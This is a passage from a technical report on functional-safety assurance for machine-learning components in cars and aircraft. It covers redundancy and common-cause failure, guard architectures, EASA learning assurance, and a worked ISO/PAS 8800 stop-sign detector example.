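The nuclear industry has dealt with the same problem for decades. The British power station Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby describe the primary one as software of about 100,000 lines, too complex for anyone to claim it has no faults. Its designers had to show only that it would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

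If two systems each fail in one of 1,000 demands, it is tempting to multiply the probabilities and claim one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby explain why this is usually wrong. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

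where p_A and p_B are the channels' failure probabilities, θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on each particular demand, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both. Suppose two pedestrian detectors never fail in good light but each miss 10% of pedestrians at dusk, and dusk accounts for 1% of encounters. Each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses at dusk are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, a hundred times the naive figure.

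Engineers often describe such dependence with a single number β, the share of each channel's failures that comes from causes common to both:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻³ for each channel, the results are:

| Shared fraction β | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 2.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 1.0×10⁻³ |

At 10%, the shared causes account for nearly all of the risk, so making both channels ten times more reliable would reduce it only tenfold instead of a hundredfold. In the traffic-jam example, the share of misses with a common cause must be even smaller. Three independent channels with a two-out-of-three vote could each miss about one obstacle in 2,400 and still meet the limit of one in two million. But if one in 800 of a channel's misses had a cause common to all three, those misses alone would reach the limit.

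Combining channels also affects false alarms. In the next table, each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty scenes.

| When the car brakes | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels asks | 10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻³ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |
| Both of two channels ask | 2×10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9×10⁻³ |
| At least two of three ask | 3×10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁻⁶ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |

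A reactor can usually tolerate an unnecessary shutdown, so it is reasonable to let either of two channels trigger one. Doing the same for an emergency brake would double the rate of ghost braking. A vote among three channels reduces both missed and false activations, but this benefit is largely lost if a common cause makes several channels fail together.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying the probabilities for two channels is justified. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in a way that violates the safety requirement, however long it operates. They multiply the probability that A fails on a given demand by the probability that B is imperfect, instead of by the probability that B fails on that demand.

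Their proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. B is either perfect or not, whatever the current demand is. A's failure on one demand therefore gives no information about whether B is imperfect.
3. The two events are independent, given their probabilities, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

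If A fails on one in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The bound is cautious because it assumes an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Testing can support a value for A down to about 10⁻⁴. The evidence for B would be a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. They also interpret aviation's strict development methods as a way to make perfection more likely, which would explain how rigour can reduce risk when nobody has measured a failure rate.

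The assessors may still be wrong about something that affects both channels, such as the safety requirement itself. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for this, so the bound becomes roughly C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, borrowing a limit that British nuclear assessors apply to claims about common causes. In the example, this gives a bound of 2×10⁻⁵. If both probabilities fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

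An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows why such doubts are justified. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever had the better health rating. The selected computer was calculating correct commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer passed on its alarm only if both control computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what counts as healthy, and this mistake kept both the control computers and the alarm from working as intended. Proving that each program met its specification would not have helped.

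The bound suits a neural network with a simple guard, such as the steering limiter. It doesn't help if the guard is also a neural network used for perception. Such a network is known to miss some obstacles, so its probability of being imperfect is 1 and the bound is no better than the one for channel A alone.

A conventional guard that works only in some conditions falls in between. Suppose a lidar guard is possibly perfect in clear air but doesn't work in fog, 1% of encounters happen in fog, and the network misses 2% of obstacles there. Fog alone then contributes 0.01 × 0.02 = 2×10⁻⁴, ten times the total bound in the earlier example.

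### Whether learned components fail independently

The doubts about multiplying probabilities go back to a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 programs, which people at two universities had written independently from the same specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov note in *Mitigating potential deviations* that later studies found the same pattern. One explanation is that independent programmers make similar mistakes because the same parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby cite further work by Knight and Leveson in which redundancy still improved reliability considerably on average, but engineers cannot tell from such an average how much a particular system has gained.

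Learned components can also share training images and labelling mistakes. Using different sensors reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. They train the camera, radar and lidar networks on separate datasets and estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario. Estimating performance by scenario would give the right answer in the example of the two detectors at dusk, because their misses are independent once the light is known. The method works only if engineers have identified every condition that makes an encounter harder for several sensors.

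Developers can also try to make the networks different from one another. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes using different types of model and different training data. Bloomfield and colleagues add different development tools and separate teams for development and testing. They recommend measuring how failures correlate instead of assuming that they are independent.

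Two small vehicles illustrate the practical difficulties. One is a modified golf cart that measures distances with both a stereo camera and a lidar. Two channels give no majority when they disagree, so its designers trusted the lidar and used the camera only as a check. The other is a radio-controlled car in which one network decides whether the track is straight or curved and passes the image to one of two specialist networks for steering. Offline tests showed a significant improvement over a single network. However, the design still depended on the first network, which sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

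The most direct way to measure dependence is to collect the cases that one detector missed and count how many the other missed too. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If a lidar detects all of the first 29 pedestrians that the camera misses, engineers can be 95% confident that the lidar misses no more than 10% of such cases. Collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters, and the result supports a joint miss rate of about 10⁻⁴. To support 10⁻⁶, the lidar would have to detect all of about 3,000 pedestrians that the camera missed, which takes about three million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. Redundancy therefore saves much testing only when engineers have other good reasons to believe that the detectors fail independently, such as different physical principles.

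Standard analyses of dependent failures look for common sources of faults, such as shared power supplies and shared software. ISO states that Part 9 of ISO 26262, which covers these analyses, does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. An analysis limited to faults would therefore miss a low sun blinding two fault-free cameras. The 2019 paper on decomposition, also listed as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*, proposes extending the analysis to such technological shortcomings.

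### Several encoders in one network

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, January 2026) proposes building the redundancy into a single network. The design is based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns raw data into lists of numbers. The transformer combines the information from all the encoders in one shared space. Decoders then produce outputs such as labelled images, boxes around objects or driving commands.

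Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent parts in ASIL decomposition, and the combining step to a voter. They intend the lidar encoder to provide enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance if the camera fails. A network that tolerates the loss of a sensor would be useful, but the paper presents a concept without experiments, and the comparison with decomposition fails in several ways.

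Each of the two requirements in a decomposition must achieve the safety goal by itself, but an encoder alone cannot brake or steer. All the encoders depend on the same combining step and decoders, so a fault in either affects every path. Engineers can test every branch of a two-out-of-three voter, and one wrong input cannot change its result if the other two agree. The transformer's combining step, by contrast, is learned, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore a camera that wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence.

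The described implementation has even less separation. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, fills in the gaps and merges the result with the camera image. A single vision transformer then encodes the merged data. A calibration error between lidar and camera could corrupt this data before the transformer receives it. The second encoder handles text, such as the driver's navigation requests, so it provides no backup for obstacle detection.

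Kirchner and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that the paths are independent. Until someone does, a safety concept would have to either treat the whole transformer as one learned component with the full integrity level or put a guard outside it.

### Choosing patterns and processors together

Even a sound combination of parts can lose its independence when engineers assign the parts to processors. A checker that runs on the same processor as the function it checks can catch some software faults, but it stops working if that processor fails. SafeDSE, a design tool that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki published in October 2026, jointly chooses a pattern for each function, such as a checker or two channels that must agree, the processors, and the order in which everything runs. It searches for the cheapest design that meets the timing and safety rules.

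Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki compared this joint search with simpler procedures on nine test cases. Every procedure that chose the patterns before the processors either failed to find a workable design in at least one case or cost more than the joint search in at least one. When the timing limits were tight, two of the four pattern-first rules failed on six of the nine cases. These two rules failed because they chose two agreeing channels for the functions at SIL 3, and waiting for both lengthened the shortest possible cycle by about half. The failures disappeared when the system could take two cycles instead of one to react to a fault. The advantage of the joint search also depends on the cost assumptions. When they allowed the checked function a lower SIL and included the cost of diverse development, a simple rule that picks the cheapest pattern did equally well.

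The tool also shows how much the IEC 61508 rule on shared computers can add to the cost of a design. In one case, the cheapest design used five processor cores. Limiting it to two raised the total cost by 64%, mainly because low-SIL functions then shared a core with higher-SIL functions and had to meet the higher SIL.

The evidence for learned components is indirect. The paper describes none of the functions as learned, and eight of the nine cases are variants of the same speech-processing program. The ninth detects edges in images. The prices are illustrative, and most of the running times are estimates. The search also slows as programs grow: it found a design and proved it was the best for every synthetic program with up to 16 functions, but for only two of the five with 24.

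SafeDSE also generates a safety argument for the chosen design. In three arguments, automatic checks supported between 49% and 62% of the lowest-level claims (16 of 31, 19 of 39 and 33 of 53). The checks cover where each part runs, its integrity level, its separation from other parts and its timing. The tool leaves engineers to support other claims, including that a checker detects the faults that matter and that shared inputs or power supplies cannot defeat the redundancy. It counts two channels as diverse if they run on different types of processor, so two copies of one neural network could pass that check and both miss the same pedestrian.

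The automatic checks also needed testing. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki corrupted 421 correct designs. The first version of their checking program accepted 230 of the corrupted designs, and the tool then produced a safety argument for each one. The current version rejects all 421.

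## Whether to assure the model or guard against it

Engineers can make a learned component acceptable by gathering evidence that the component itself is good enough, or by arranging the system so that safety depends on the component as little as possible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the first aim "safe AI" and the second "safe use of AI". They observe that developers rely more on the first as the learned share of a system grows, but argue that safety requires them to rely more on the second.

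*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), an earlier and longer work, calls the two positions the trustworthiness perspective and the dependability perspective. A design can lie anywhere between them, depending on how much its safety argument relies on the quality of the model.

### Why critical parts have to be understood

The dependability position starts from how engineers justify confidence in conventional critical software. Testing alone cannot justify it because the tests would take too long, just as nobody can test a car for three billion hours. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without a failure, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without one.

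Engineers do better with conventional software because they also examine how it works. If this leaves them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, then n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n hours without a failure likely, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 hours of operation in the first year would need about 10,000 hours of such testing, which is feasible. The first year's record then supports a prediction for the second year, when more copies are in use.

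This shortcut does not work for a perception network, because the calculation requires some confidence that the software has no faults, and such networks are known to get some images wrong. Reviewers also cannot find reasons for the network's behaviour in its weights. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

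They therefore treat learned parts much as critical industries have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin. Engineers assume little about it and surround it with parts they understand. The clearest case is an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, however badly the learned controller navigates. Designers can sometimes change their plans to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle on an isolated track does not need sophisticated learned perception.

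### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has developed the other position in detail. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, describes what it calls learning assurance. Aviation normally approves software by checking that developers derived it from requirements. EASA keeps this approach for the system as a whole but accepts that it needs major changes for parts that learn. Developers instead have to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They need evidence on several points:

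- The data is correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate.
- The model performs adequately on operational data it has not seen before.
- The model is robust in all foreseeable conditions.
- Developers, authorities and accident investigators can get an explanation of how the model produced its results.

AMLAS, the method from York, asks for similar evidence.

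EASA expects that some developers will not meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. They can cover the remaining risk with a monitor that checks the component's output and a conventional backup that takes over. EASA adds this guard last, to fill gaps in the evidence about the model, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby start with the guard and treat evidence about the model as a welcome addition.

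Aviation's rules on this are still being written. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human user present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

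The industry is writing its own process standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) set a publication target of June 2026, but the working group's page on EUROCAE's website gives the end of 2026. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still describes the standard as in development.

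### Where each side gives way

A guard cannot react to a danger it does not detect, and in ordinary traffic only learned components detect most dangers well. This is the best argument for gathering evidence about the model, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge it. A conventional emergency brake deals with forward collisions, which are only some of the 37 categories in an American study of 5.9 million accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes were of no use against side collisions at intersections. Some dangers involve no collision, as when robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews.

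A guard with learned perception could recognize more of these situations, and earlier, so it could react more gently. But then somebody still has to produce evidence about a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that vehicles and many other systems need both perspectives.

Evidence about the model also has limits, as EASA acknowledges. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would at first accept supervised learning only in items below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only up to level D. Its reasons are that there is little operational experience and that nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate levels C and D with failure rates of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, whereas aviation allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in 10⁹ hours.

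More research on robustness may not close this gap. Methods that guarantee robustness work only for fairly simple networks so far, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even such a guarantee would fall short of what engineers want. A robust network gives the same answer when the image changes slightly, but that answer can be wrong.

For the most critical functions, designers who follow aviation guidance therefore still need a guard. Under ARP4754A, a network at level C, just within EASA's limit, is acceptable if an independent conventional part at level A can prevent the catastrophe by itself. The separation has to be outside the learned component, because EASA does not allow designers to lower the level of individual items inside it.

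### Layers of guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of combining learned parts with guards. The table lists their main designs for a vehicle that uses learned perception to build a picture of its surroundings and a planner to act on that picture.

| Design | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning without a guard | Not assured |
| The same, with a conventional backup guard that has its own sensing | Assured, if the guard covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
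| A conventional check on the planner's actions that uses the same learned picture | Not assurable, because an error in the picture misleads both |
| The same check with its own picture from a second, different perception system | Not assurable unless the system also compares the two pictures |
| Two different perception systems that build one shared picture, with a check on actions | Weakly assured |
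| The weakly assured design plus a conventional backup guard | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |

The idea behind the last design comes from nuclear power. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strict safety target. The limitation system is there mainly to avoid shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

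A car's planner might take an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup guard would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety layer between the two might detect the same obstruction earlier and change lanes. This layer only has to make hard braking rare, so weak evidence about its network can be enough to support that claim.

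This reasoning is sound for hazards that the backup can handle. A forward-looking backup never acts on a cyclist approaching from the side, so the weakly assured layer becomes the last line of defence. The word "assured" in the table therefore applies to one hazard at a time.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extending the coverage with several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions such as dense traffic or motorway driving. Another component would recognize the conditions and choose the guard. They think this component might not need machine learning, but safety would then depend on it choosing correctly. The radio-controlled car described earlier had the same weakness.

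### Five options from 2020

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, a 2020 paper by Akihisa Morikawa and Yutaka Matsubara, had already described approaches between the two positions some years earlier. It lists five ways to bring a learned component into line with functional safety standards. The last column adds the main difficulty with each.

| Concept | What engineers have to show | Main difficulty |
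|---|---|---|
| Guard | An independent monitor meets the full integrity level | The monitor may need learned perception |
| Redundancy | Three or more different networks work independently | The networks may fail on the same inputs |
| Process assessment | The team followed a controlled learning process and recorded it | A careful process can still produce a poor model |
| Measured failure rate | Dangerous failures are rarer than a set limit | Strict limits need too many tests |
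| Proven in use | The component has a good service record | Retraining or a new environment weakens the record |

The guard is the simplest form of the dependability position, while the last three concepts involve gathering evidence about the component itself. Redundancy has elements of both, since it assumes that each network will sometimes be wrong but still relies on the networks as a group.

Morikawa and Matsubara borrowed a rule for redundancy from ISO 26262, which treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe and requires no further measures against it. They suggest that the rule might also cover wrong outputs from three or more networks if the networks use different inputs, or if separate teams train different models on different data. The rule makes sense for hardware because each fault is rare, but network errors are too common for it. If three networks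 each missed 7% of pedestrians, like the one in the SMIRK examples, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same person in about 0.03% of cases, which is more than Pai's budget of 0.02% for a runway sign.

For process assessment, Morikawa and Matsubara examined whether four techniques for explaining networks could support activities that safety standards require, such as specifying requirements, checking that the implementation matches them, and testing with knowledge of the internal structure. None of the techniques fully supported any of these activities. They also adapted Automotive SPICE, the car industry's usual scheme for assessing software development, to the training of networks. They judged that the adapted scheme fully covered quality management but did not support the other activities. An assessor would get good records of how the team trained the model, but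 not the understanding of the model that Bloomfield and Rushby want for critical parts.

### End-to-end driving models

Both positions rely on boundaries inside the system. An end-to-end driving model has few, because a single network turns sensor data into a path or steering commands.

A guard with its own sensors can still supervise an end-to-end model. It needs only the proposed path and its own view of the obstacles, so Bansal and colleagues could put their lidar guard behind such a model without changing the proof. The model may not produce the explicit list of objects that a simpler guard would read. Some models do, and the list can be useful even though the same network generates it. In most of the end-to-end planners' collisions described earlier, the planner had detected the object, so a check of the path against the model's own detections would at least have included it. In the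 other collisions, a guard would have needed independent perception to detect the object.

The list is much weaker as evidence about the model. The network doesn't have to base its path on the objects it reports, so a correct list does not show that the path is safe. Developers cannot set a separate requirement for perception, such as 90% recall, and expect meeting it to determine how the car drives. They have to test the driving as a whole, which takes impossibly long when accident targets are strict. The whole network must also meet the integrity level of the worst hazard it can cause, unless something outside it prevents that hazard. End-to-end designs therefore weaken the case for assuring the model more than they weaken the case for guarding against it.

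Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose restoring the boundaries. Foundation models are large general-purpose networks, including language models and models that combine images and text. These would help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations, which conventional software can check and reason about. The models would not control the vehicle directly, and a Simplex layer underneath would switch to a verified controller when necessary.

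Zheng and colleagues also specify what information should cross the boundary. A perception component that reports a pedestrian should supply its evidence, its uncertainty, the time and place the report applies to, and the conditions in which it is reliable. If it cannot identify an object, it should report "unknown". The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and they acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description. If the network misses a pedestrian, the description omits the pedestrian too, and a plan to drive on can satisfy every rule.

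### Language models behind a checker

A language model can propose a schedule, a program or a sequence of actions, and another tool can often check the proposal. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an external check essential because these models have huge numbers of individually rare defects that further training and careful instructions will never completely remove. When conventional software can check the answer, it doesn't matter how the model produced it.

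EASA (2026) takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, they have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

In a common arrangement, the language model translates a requirement into a formal language, a verification tool returns an error or a counterexample, and the model tries again until its version passes. If the tool sometimes accepts bad proposals, this loop has the retry problem that Wan and colleagues described, and the tool's feedback may even steer the model towards proposals that the tool wrongly accepts. Even with a perfect tool, the formal version can be free of contradictions and still leave out part of the original requirement.

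GURU, a system from the American company MSBAI, takes the separation further. Grosvenor and colleagues developed it for engineering simulations, satellite operations and similar work. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics solver or similar reference makes the decision. Narrower learned models do the planning, while the language model only translates what the user wants into the system's internal language and helps people review the evidence.

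In one test, GURU set up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes that were new to it. In 100 cases with one attempt each, 74% of the simulations converged on a stable solution, compared with under 1% previously. In another test, on the risk of collisions in orbit, a learned model combined with validated orbit calculations scored highest of five methods, which included fully fine-tuned language models. The division of authority therefore did not reduce accuracy in that task. For reactor control, several parts of the design are still research targets.

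These results are better evidence of usefulness than of safety. A simulation that fails to converge wastes computing time but harms nobody, so the airflow test gives little indication of how well the rules engine would prevent accidents. Convergence also shows only that the solver found a stable answer for the shape it received. GURU can derive shapes from images, and if it gets a wing's shape wrong, the solver will calculate the airflow for that incorrect shape.

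## What the safety concept document should contain

Designers use the safety concept document to record whether they rely on the model, on a guard or on both, because other people must be able to build on that decision and check it.

The safety concept sets out the design and what it must achieve. The safety case, which people often confuse with it, is the argument that the finished system meets those requirements. For a stop-sign detector, the safety concept might require the network to find the sign in 95% of camera images. The safety case would contain the test results, the reasons for trusting the tests and the reasons 95% is enough. SafeDSE selects a design, which belongs in a safety concept, and generates an argument, which belongs in a safety case.

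HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed a safety case report for automated vehicles with evidence on the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management systems. The report would also have to explain why this evidence together supports the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Nobody can write that explanation without a precise claim to support, which is a practical reason to finish the safety concept first.

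### The contents list

| Entry | Question it answers | A weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System and operating domain | What is the system, and where and when may it operate? | "Urban roads in normal weather" |
| 2. Hazards and safety goals | What could the whole system do that might injure someone? | "Misclassification", which is an error of the component and not a state of the vehicle |
| 3. Component boundary and interfaces | Which steps belong to the learned component, and what data crosses the line? | A box labelled "AI" with an arrow to "vehicle control" |
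| 4. Allocated safety requirements | What must each part do, how well, and for which inputs? | "The detector shall be highly accurate" |
| 5. Table from hazard to evidence | Which element prevents each hazard, to what level or budget, and how will anyone know? | A row whose only evidence is "testing" |
| 6. Known insufficiencies and triggers | On which inputs does the component fail although nothing has broken? | "Performance may decline in poor conditions" |
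| 7. Guards, reaction times, fallbacks and safe states | What happens in the seconds after a wrong output? | "The system enters a safe state" |
| 8. Independence argument | What could defeat two protections at once? | "The sensors are diverse" |
| 9. Assumptions about other subsystems | What must other teams deliver for the concept to hold? | An assumption that the other team has never seen |
| 10. Acceptance criteria | Which result would make the developers reject the system? | A threshold that somebody chose after seeing the results |
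| 11. Triggers for revision | Which changes or findings reopen the document? | "Annual review" |

Most of these eleven entries are ordinary functional safety practice, and the sixth corresponds to a document that ISO/PAS 8800 requires for AI systems. No single standard prescribes exactly this list.

### The stop-sign detector

BSI's worked example from January 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), shows how hard some of the entries are to fill in. It applies the specification to a network that detects traffic signs for an automated vehicle. The example goes through the process once and omits some of the requirements, so its gaps are places where a real team would have more to write, not defects in a real car.

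**System and operating domain.** The detector is part of an automated driving platform with several parallel channels of information. A video camera is the main source of information about road signs. The detector's results go into an object database, which combines them with data from other channels, tracks the objects and estimates where they are. A decision component uses the database to control the vehicle.

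The operating domain follows the structure of ISO 34503, a standard for describing such domains, and the developers add detail as they learn which conditions affect the detector. Hawkins gives a simplified list of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Rain and fog each have four grades, from "none" to "high". "High" fog is imprecise because two testers could grade the same morning differently. Visibility in metres would let them agree, and the vehicle could measure it.

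The example also gives no speed range, although the required detection distance of 80 metres is enough only up to a certain speed. Suppose the car takes one second to confirm a sign and half a second to react, then brakes gently at 3 m/s². It can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling at about 64 km/h or less. Many rural roads in Britain have a limit of 60 mph (97 km/h), so the document would have to exclude these roads, require the car to slow down before junctions or require detection from further away.

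**Hazards and safety goals.** If the car misses a stop sign, it may drive into a junction without stopping. If it reacts to a sign that isn't there, the car behind may hit it, or other drivers may overtake suddenly. The same can happen if the car misjudges a sign's position. For example, it might brake on a motorway for a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving it. The safety goals are that the car stops at every stop sign that applies to it and does not stop for any other.

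The detector's developers get these hazards from the vehicle-level process under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and similar standards, rather than working them out themselves. ISO places hazard analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

**Component boundary and interfaces.** The AI system has three functions:

- The first prepares the camera images. It may even out the light, remove noise and resize them, and it may reject images that are too dark or noisy or that come from a damaged camera.
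- The second draws a box around each object.
- The third gives the contents of each box a label, such as "stop sign".

The data crossing the boundary to the object database is therefore a list of boxes and labels. The boxes are in image coordinates, and the database turns them into positions on the road.

### Three requirements and what they leave open

From an analysis of the vehicle, Hawkins derives three safety requirements. In plain words, they are:

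1. The component must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames (single camera images) in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. The AI system must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement can be read in at least two ways. It probably means that more than 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections. But a developer could also take it to forbid only false detections made with more than 99% confidence, in which case a detector that constantly reported nonexistent signs at 98% confidence would comply. A clearer version would be "false detections in no more than 1% of frames without a stop sign".

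Even that version permits phantom signs in 360 of the 36,000 frames that a car records in an hour at ten frames per second. If these were scattered over the hour, they would do little harm, because the decision component can wait for several detections. But if the network misclassifies a certain kind of billboard as a stop sign in every frame for the eight seconds in which the car approaches and brakes, the car will stop for each such billboard, and four of them an hour would still be within the limit.

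The third requirement does not fit the boundary, because the AI system only outputs a box in an image, and the database, which is outside the AI system, estimates where the sign stands. This matters because the width of a box around a distant object is a poor guide to distance. Suppose a sign 80 metres away is nine pixels wide in the image. If the box is one pixel too wide, a distance calculated from its width is about eight metres too short, even though the box overlaps the correct one by 90%. Engineers could extend the boundary to include the position estimate, or assign the 1.2 metres to the database and give the detector a separate limit on its boxes.

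### From missed frames to missed signs

The vehicle runs a stop sign when it misses the sign, not when it misses a frame. Hawkins starts from the right place, a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and divides by the number of signs the vehicle is likely to meet in that distance. The example gives neither number. With invented ones, if the car may miss one sign in 10,000 miles and meets 500 signs per 1,000 miles, the limit is

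0.1 / 500 = 2×10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter

The system architect then has to decide how many detections the car needs before it acts on a sign. At 50 km/h, with the reaction time and gentle braking used above, the car needs 39 metres to stop, which leaves the preceding 41 metres to recognize the sign. At ten frames per second, that is 29 frames. If the decision component requires detections in at least 15 of them, a network that misses 5% of frames would fail to recognize about one sign in a trillion if its misses were independent, but one in 20 if they always came together. On the invented figures, one in 20 is 25 signs in 1,000 miles, 250 times the limit.

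Both networks meet the 95% requirement, so the document needs a further requirement on whole encounters, as with Pai's runway signs. Here, the requirement might be that the detector finds the sign in at least 15 of the 29 usable frames for all but one sign in 5,000.

The 95% requirement also counts frames recorded too late for a detection to help. After the first 29 frames, a car that brakes to a stop records about 51 more as it approaches the sign, which is then large and easy to recognize. If the network detects the sign in all 51, it can miss it in 4 of the first 29, or 14%, and still reach 95% overall. The requirement should therefore apply to the frames in which a detection can still affect the outcome.

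The next translation loses more information, because Hawkins replaces the three requirements with a single machine-learning requirement for training and comparing networks, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision combines the share of real signs that the network finds with the share of its detections that are right, over all possible confidence thresholds. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps the true one enough. A network that made no false detections but found only 90% of the signs, even at the lowest confidence threshold, would score exactly 0.90 but fail the 95% requirement. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements. It would be simpler to keep the three as separate requirements and use the combined score only to compare candidates.

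### One row for each hazard

A reviewer will probably read the fifth entry first. The table below fills it in for the stop-sign detector. "Open" marks a value that the example does not give, and the per-sign figure is the invented one from above.

| Hazard | Elements responsible | Level or budget | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car runs a stop sign | Detector, object database, decision component | Integrity level open; 2×10⁻⁴ per sign for all three together | About 15,000 separate signs without a miss |
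| The car stops although there is no sign | Detector, check against a map | Rate per hour open | Long drives past billboards and other lookalikes |
| The car obeys a sign meant for another road | Object database, with boxes from the detector | Position error of 1.2 metres; permitted frequency open | Drives past signs whose positions surveyors have measured |
| The car runs a stop sign because the camera is damaged | Image check, fallback | Reaction time open | Tests with covered, dirty and faulty cameras |

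In the first row, the budget covers the database, the detector and the decision component. If the database is allowed to lose a sign once in 10,000 encounters, only half of the budget remains for the other two. In the example, the database has limited capacity, so it has to merge and discard objects. On a crowded street it might discard a stop sign that the network had detected correctly, and testing the network alone would not reveal this.

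### Requirements go down and shortfalls come back

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a two-way exchange between the vehicle engineers and the AI developers. The vehicle engineers provide the safety requirements and a first definition of the input space, and the AI developers refine both. According to Hawkins's summary of the rules, the AI developers must be able to trace each refined requirement either to something they received (a safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario) or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. They must also justify why the refined requirements are adequate.

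The AI developers must tell the vehicle's engineers if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of the input space, because the developers usually cannot solve such a problem alone. They can retrain the network, but only the engineers can lower the vehicle's speed, add a sensor or keep it off the road in fog.

The specification calls for a set of work products, which are the documents and other results that each phase must deliver. For the phases in the example they are:

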